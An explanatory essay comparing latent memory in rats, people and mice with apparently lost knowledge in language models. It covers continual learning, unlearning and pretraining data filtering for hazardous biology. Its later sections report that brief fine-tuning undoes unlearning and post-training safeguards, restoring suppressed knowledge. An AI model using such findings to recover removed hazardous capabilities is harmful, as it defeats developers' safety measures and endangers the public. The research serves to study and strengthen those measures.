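In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze once a day. Some rats found food in the goal box every day, some never did, and a third group first found it on day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data, shows that on day 12 the third group did as well as the rats that had found food from the start. One meal can't have taught them the route, so they must have learned much of it while exploring the maze without food, which psychologists call latent learning.

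These rats hadn't lost an ability, but their behavior fits the explanation that a trigger was missing. Until day 11 they had no reason to head straight for the goal box, but by their next run they had one. Hunger wasn't the difference between the groups, since Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* labels all three as hungry.

Some psychologists who believed that animals learn only through reward objected that the unfed rats had been rewarded too, because a rat may find it pleasant to be lifted out of a maze and returned to its home cage. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* adds that rats that never found food also improved a little, as we would expect if they were right. So the experiment may not show that rats can learn without any reward. But it still shows that the rats knew more about the maze than their running revealed, which is enough to say that they had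 a latent ability.

Critics have also questioned what the rats learned. Tolman and Honzik concluded that they learned the layout of the maze, but a rat could do equally well on day 12 if it had only learned which turns lead to dead ends. One way to test for a mental map would be to block the usual route and see whether the rats take the shortest remaining one. The sudden improvement is good evidence that the rats had learned something about the maze before day 11, but it reveals little about what they had learned.

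### What relearning saves

A person who once knew a poem may be unable to recite a line of it, even when she wants to and somebody asks. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published the first systematic experiments on memory in 1885, found a way to detect what might be left. He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and measured how much less work it took to learn them again. The saving is:

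*saving = (trials to learn − trials to relearn) ÷ trials to learn*

If a list takes 20 trials to learn and 8 to relearn, the saving is (20 − 8) ÷ 20, or 60 per cent. The saving is zero if relearning takes all 20 trials and 100 per cent if the person still knows the list.

*Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2023) shows what this number means if each trial adds the same amount to the strength of a memory. Suppose a person needs 20 units of strength to recite the list, and each trial adds one. If the strength later falls to 12 units, she needs 8 more trials, which saves her 12 of the original 20. This saving of 60 per cent equals the share of the strength that remains. It doesn't depend on how well she first learned the list. If she had stopped after 10 trials, with an easier standard of success, her strength would have fallen from 10 units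 to 6 and she would have needed 4 more trials, which is also a saving of 60 per cent.

Ebbinghaus's results fit this assumption well. His saving after 24 hours was about 34 per cent. In another experiment, a set of lists took him 1,270 seconds to learn with no earlier study, but 454 seconds if he had repeated them 64 times the day before. Each repetition took about 40 seconds and saved him nearly 13 the next day, which is again about a third.

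If learning isn't so regular, the saving is harder to interpret. When the last few trials each add very little strength, a small loss can take many trials to make up, so the saving will understate how much the person remembers. Murre and Chessa also discuss the problem that people get better at learning lists, which is why Ebbinghaus practised for a long time before his experiments.

A new list can show how much of a saving comes from such practice. Suppose the person who relearned her old list in 8 trials needs 14 trials, instead of the original 20, to learn a new list of the same length. Six of the 12 trials she saved on the old list may then be due to her being better at learning lists. Compared with the new list, she saved 6 trials out of 14 on the old one, or 43 per cent.

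Even a saving that survives this check can have more than one cause. The whole memory may have weakened, or she may have kept some syllables and lost the others. It is also possible that the memory is complete but hard to reach, and that a few trials are enough to find it. Hints can help with this last possibility. Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone found in 1966 that people who had studied lists of words grouped by category recalled more of them when they heard the category names. A word that someone recalls only after a hint was still in her memory, provided she didn't guess it. (Many people who hear "a kind of bird" will say "sparrow" without having seen the list.)

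### Reaching a memory with light

*Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* explains that when an animal fails a memory test, researchers often can't tell whether it never formed the memory, failed to keep it or can't recall it. In 2015, Ryan and colleagues found a way to distinguish these possibilities in mice.

Researchers gave mice electric shocks in a chamber and labelled the brain cells that were active at the time, so that blue light could later switch the same cells on. Right afterwards, they injected some of the mice with a drug that stops cells making new proteins, which prevented the usual strengthening of the connections between cells. A day later, untreated mice froze in fear when returned to the chamber, but the treated mice froze much less.

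The researchers then put both groups in a different chamber and shone the light. The treated mice froze about as much as the untreated ones, and neither group froze when the light was off. Mice that had been in the first chamber without any shocks didn't freeze when the light activated their labelled cells, so the light itself wasn't frightening. The next day, the treated mice still showed little fear in the chamber where they had received the shocks. The light had made them react as if they remembered the shocks, but it hadn't restored their ability to react that way to the chamber itself.

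Researchers have found similar effects in mice that forgot for other reasons:

- *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports an experiment on mice that received shocks at 17 days old, an age from which mice normally forget such events. Light brought back the fear when they were 63 days old.
- In *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus*, mice had only brief training about where objects were and seemed to have forgotten it after a day. With the light on, they again spent more time exploring the object that somebody had moved.
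- *Optogenetics*, a review, describes mice with a condition like early Alzheimer's disease. When researchers used light to strengthen the connections leading to the labelled cells, the mice recovered their long-term memory.

These results are strong evidence that at least part of the memory's basis survived forgetting, because a flash of light carries no information about where a mouse received a shock. However, *Engram neurons* describes the recall as widely replicated but partial, and *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* warns that the light also affects other nearby cells, so the labelled cells may not account for all of the improvement.

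Researchers also disagree about what blocks the memory. *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* (Gisquet-Verrier, 2022) describes Ryan and Frankland's proposal that weaker connections make the memory cells harder to reach. *Rehebbilitating Memory* (Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio, 2016) agrees that the drugged mice have trouble with recall, but denies that the missing changes in the cells explain it. Alternatively, an animal that forms a memory while drugged may recall it best when the drug is acting again. The mouse would then lack part of the cue, and its memory would need no repair.

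If weak connections caused the loss, whether the mice kept the basis of their ability depends partly on how we describe the ability. The cells that hold the memory survived, and light could still activate them. But to freeze on seeing a chamber, a mouse also needs a path from the sight of the chamber to those cells, and the drug prevented that path from forming properly. We can say either that access to the memory was blocked or that the mouse lacked part of the basis of a larger ability, recognising the place.

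### Spurious forgetting

Neural networks often get much worse at an old task when they train on a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models may still have the knowledge they seem to lose this way.

To control exactly which facts their model learned, researchers invented 200,000 people and gave each one a birthday, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and an employer's city. They trained the model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then on questions and answers about the same people, and finally on questions about 20,000 people it had not seen before. Its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within the first 150 of the final stage's 62,500 steps, and had risen only to about 20 per cent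 by the end.

Copies of the model from different stages of training were each trained on half of the old questions and tested on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored close to 100 per cent, and a copy from the end of training scored 96 per cent.

One invented person's birthday gives no information about another's, so this extra training can't have supplied the test answers. Zheng and colleagues expected a model without the facts to score close to zero. Comparing the two scores also understates the recovery, because the later score required the whole answer to be right, while the earlier 10 per cent counted only the first token.

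The strongest evidence is that the model recovered answers it hadn't practised, just as the pianist recovered the other thirty-five pieces. The speed of the recovery is weaker evidence, because the model practised half of the old questions, which is a lot of material.

Zheng and colleagues say the model lost its "task alignment", its ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. They write performance as the sum of task alignment and underlying knowledge, but a product would fit their results better. If it were a sum, a model that kept all its knowledge should have answered a good share of the questions correctly even with no alignment, but this one answered about a tenth of them correctly.

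The changes in the weights support this explanation. The first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as the earlier training on how to answer questions, while later steps changed them in different directions. This suggests that the early steps mostly undid the model's training in answering and left its knowledge of the facts intact. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes that the disruption mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If so, a model that could finish an answer correctly could still fail because it starts the answer badly.

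Zheng and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss by keeping the lowest layers of the network fixed during new training. This raised accuracy from 11 to 44 per cent, while the best of the other methods they tried reached 22 per cent. The recovery test showed that the model could still score well above 44 per cent.

As with the mice, we can describe this as blocked access to the facts or as the loss of part of a larger ability. The model kept the facts, but for a while it couldn't answer questions about them. "Spurious forgetting" is a good name if we mean the facts, but the loss would be real for anyone relying on the answers.

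### Forgetting that reverses by itself

Zheng and colleagues' model needed some of the old questions to recover. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a model that partly recovered without any of them. Palit, Draye and colleagues also used invented people, but they controlled which answers each group had. For example, everyone in group A came from one set of cities, and everyone in group B came from another. After the model had learned both groups, they trained it only on new people with answers from B's set.

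The model's recall of the facts about A quickly collapsed. Much of it came back as training on the new people continued, though A never reappeared in the data, and then it slowly declined. When the new people's answers came from both sets, recall of both A and B declined slowly, without a collapse.

Palit and colleagues explain this with a small model of memory in which each fact has a key, roughly the question, and a value, the answer. The keys are partly alike:

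*key = √α × (part shared by all facts) + √(1 − α) × (part specific to this fact)*

Training on a new fact changes how the network processes every similar key. If all the new answers come from B's set, these changes have something in common, so they push the hidden states of all the old facts in the same direction. The push is proportional to α. If the keys share nothing, there is no collapse.

Suppose the right answer for someone in A is Boston, which scores 8. The next best city in A's set scores 6, and the best city in B's set, Chicago, scores 5. If the common push adds 4 to every city in B's set, Chicago scores 9 and the model gives the wrong answer. But Boston still outscores every other city in A's set, so removing the push would make the model's answer right again.

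The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Suppose the part specific to a fact has a length of 3, and the shared part, at right angles to it, grows from 0 to 4. The total length is then 5, so after rescaling to a length of 1, the specific part has shrunk from 1 to 0.6. Early in training, this helps with the new facts because their specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once those parts point to the right answers, the shared part weakens them, so further training shrinks it, which also brings back the old facts.

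To test this explanation, Palit and colleagues took a language model trained on the invented people, calculated the average change in the scores for A, and subtracted it. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. So a common shift had caused the collapse by blocking access to facts that were still there. The slow decline came from separate changes to individual facts, which built up and gradually damaged the basis.

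They then tested an ordinary pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, and tracked its recall of real facts it had already learned. When they trained it on invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities and languages, recall of the old facts collapsed and recovered as before. When they trained it on real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered on its own. Their explanation is that the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shared part stayed useful and training never reduced it.

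But when Palit and colleagues removed the largest single component from the change in each weight matrix, most of the old facts came back in both cases. Removing a random component of the same size made no difference. A tester who saw only the scores in the experiment with products would have concluded that the model had lost the facts for good. However, the study covered only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

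In other cases, an ability may return without any change to the model's weights. Palit and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kotha and others in which a different prompt restored abilities that language models seemed to have lost. The earlier prompts had kept those abilities from showing, as the lack of food had with the rats.

### Removing knowledge on purpose

Developers sometimes want to remove material from a trained model, such as private data or copyrighted text. "Unlearning" methods adjust the model so that, ideally, it behaves as if it had never been trained on that material. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested whether these methods remove knowledge or only hide it. In one experiment, they applied 100 successive removals to a model with about six billion weights, using either moderate or harsh settings. They then briefly trained the model on the removed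 material.

| Accuracy on | Before removal | After removal | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed material, moderate settings | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| Material to be kept, moderate settings | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Removed material, harsh settings | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Material to be kept, harsh settings | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The return to 80.0 per cent may not show that the ability survived, because the further training used the removed material and could have retaught it. The second row is better evidence, because the model also recovered its accuracy on the material it was meant to keep, which wasn't in the further training. The two sets contained similar kinds of text, so training on one may have helped with the other, but a brief round of training could hardly have taught the model everything again.

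The same training barely helped the model that went through removal at the harsh settings, so the training alone was not enough to produce the recovery. This is only a rough control, because removal may have damaged that model so badly that it could no longer learn.

Changing the prompt, even by adding worked examples, didn't restore the ability in the moderately altered model, so the model probably didn't just need clearer instructions. Xu and colleagues also measured how far each model's hidden states had moved from their original positions. After removal, the average distance was about 12 with moderate settings and 133 with harsh ones. Further training reduced these to about 1 and 105. Accuracy had collapsed in both models, but the distances already differed before any attempt to restore the ability.

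Retraining on a small fraction of the removed material usually restored performance. In one case, Xu and colleagues removed material more selectively and then trained the model further only on unrelated text. Accuracy on the removed material rose from 27.8 to 31.5 per cent, still well below its original level. They call this loss "seemingly irreversible", and the "seemingly" is warranted because their test of reversibility allows only a limited amount of training. With enough of the original material and enough time, almost any model could learn it again, but relearning it would not be evidence that any of it had survived.

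### Models that never had the knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about a hazardous area of biology before training, so that there would be nothing to unlearn afterwards. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on ordinary data. The models trained on filtered data did much worse than the others on questions about that area but about as well on everything else.

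O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on the missing subject. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to this training through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. By comparison, several hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo the safeguards that developers add after a model's main training. We would expect this difference if those safeguards only block access to knowledge, while a filtered model has to learn it for the first time.

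The comparison is even clearer when the training text is unrelated to the subject. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on unrelated encyclopedia articles, a safeguard designed to suppress the knowledge quickly stopped working, but the filtered models didn't improve at all. The articles couldn't have taught the subject to either kind of model, so the suppressed model must still have had the knowledge.

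The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. In the notation *x can do A, given C*, they could answer given the passage but not without it. They lacked only the information, which is a missing means, like the missing racquet, and can be supplied without changing any weights. So it is misleading to say without qualification that a filtered model can't answer such questions, especially if the model has a search tool.

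O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Someone with the equipment for a hundred steps could probably run many thousands. Their result shows that the models had a lot to learn, but it doesn't show that they could never learn it.

The three explanations apply to the cases as follows.

| Case | Basis destroyed and rebuilt | Access blocked | Trigger or means missing |
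|---|---|---|---|
| Unfed rats | Unlikely, since one meal can't teach a route | Nothing suggests a block | Best explanation: they had no reason to head for the goal |
| List relearned with a 60% saving | Probably in part, if the memory had weakened | Possible | Possible if a hint is enough |
| Mice given the drug | The path from the chamber to the memory may have been missing | Best explanation for the memory itself | Possible if the drug's effects were part of the cue |
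| Invented people (Zheng and colleagues) | A few of the facts at most | Best explanation for the facts | Not tested by changing only the prompt |
| Collapse in the model of Palit and colleagues | No, since removing the common shift restores the facts | Best explanation | Unlikely, since the weights had changed |
| Later decline in the same model | Best explanation for the loss, with no rebuilding | Only a small part | Unlikely |
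| Moderate unlearning | Possibly in part, since training used the removed material | Best explanation | Unlikely, since new prompts didn't help |
| Harsh unlearning | Probably destroyed, and not rebuilt | Can't be ruled out | Unlikely |
| Filtered models | Never built | Nothing to block | The information was missing, and a passage supplied it |

### When a quick return is misleading

A Spanish speaker can learn Portuguese quickly even if she has never studied it. If she studied it at school and has since forgotten it, her speed in a new course doesn't show whether she retained any of it.

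A model may relearn something quickly even if it retained none of the original knowledge. For example, a model that has lost its knowledge of one area of chemistry may still know the rest of chemistry, which would help it learn the lost area faster from scratch. As with elicitation, checking for this requires a well-matched control, and a natural choice is a model trained on data with that area filtered out. If both models learn the area at the same rate, quick relearning is no evidence that the first model retained any knowledge of it.

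The training material may also imply the test answers. A model that trains on half of a set of multiplication problems and then gets the other half right may have recovered its ability to multiply, or it may only have learned a method that works for all of them. Zheng and colleagues' test is therefore more convincing for facts such as birthdays than for skills.

Sometimes a model's score rises even though it has neither kept nor relearned the knowledge being tested. O'Brien and colleagues trained some filtered models on documents that were deliberately wrong about the hazardous subject, hoping to make the missing knowledge harder to learn. The models' scores on questions about the subject often rose instead. False documents shouldn't teach a model the right answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models learned enough of the subject's vocabulary to exploit clues in the questions.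 A tester who saw only the scores might have thought the models were recovering an ability that they had never had.
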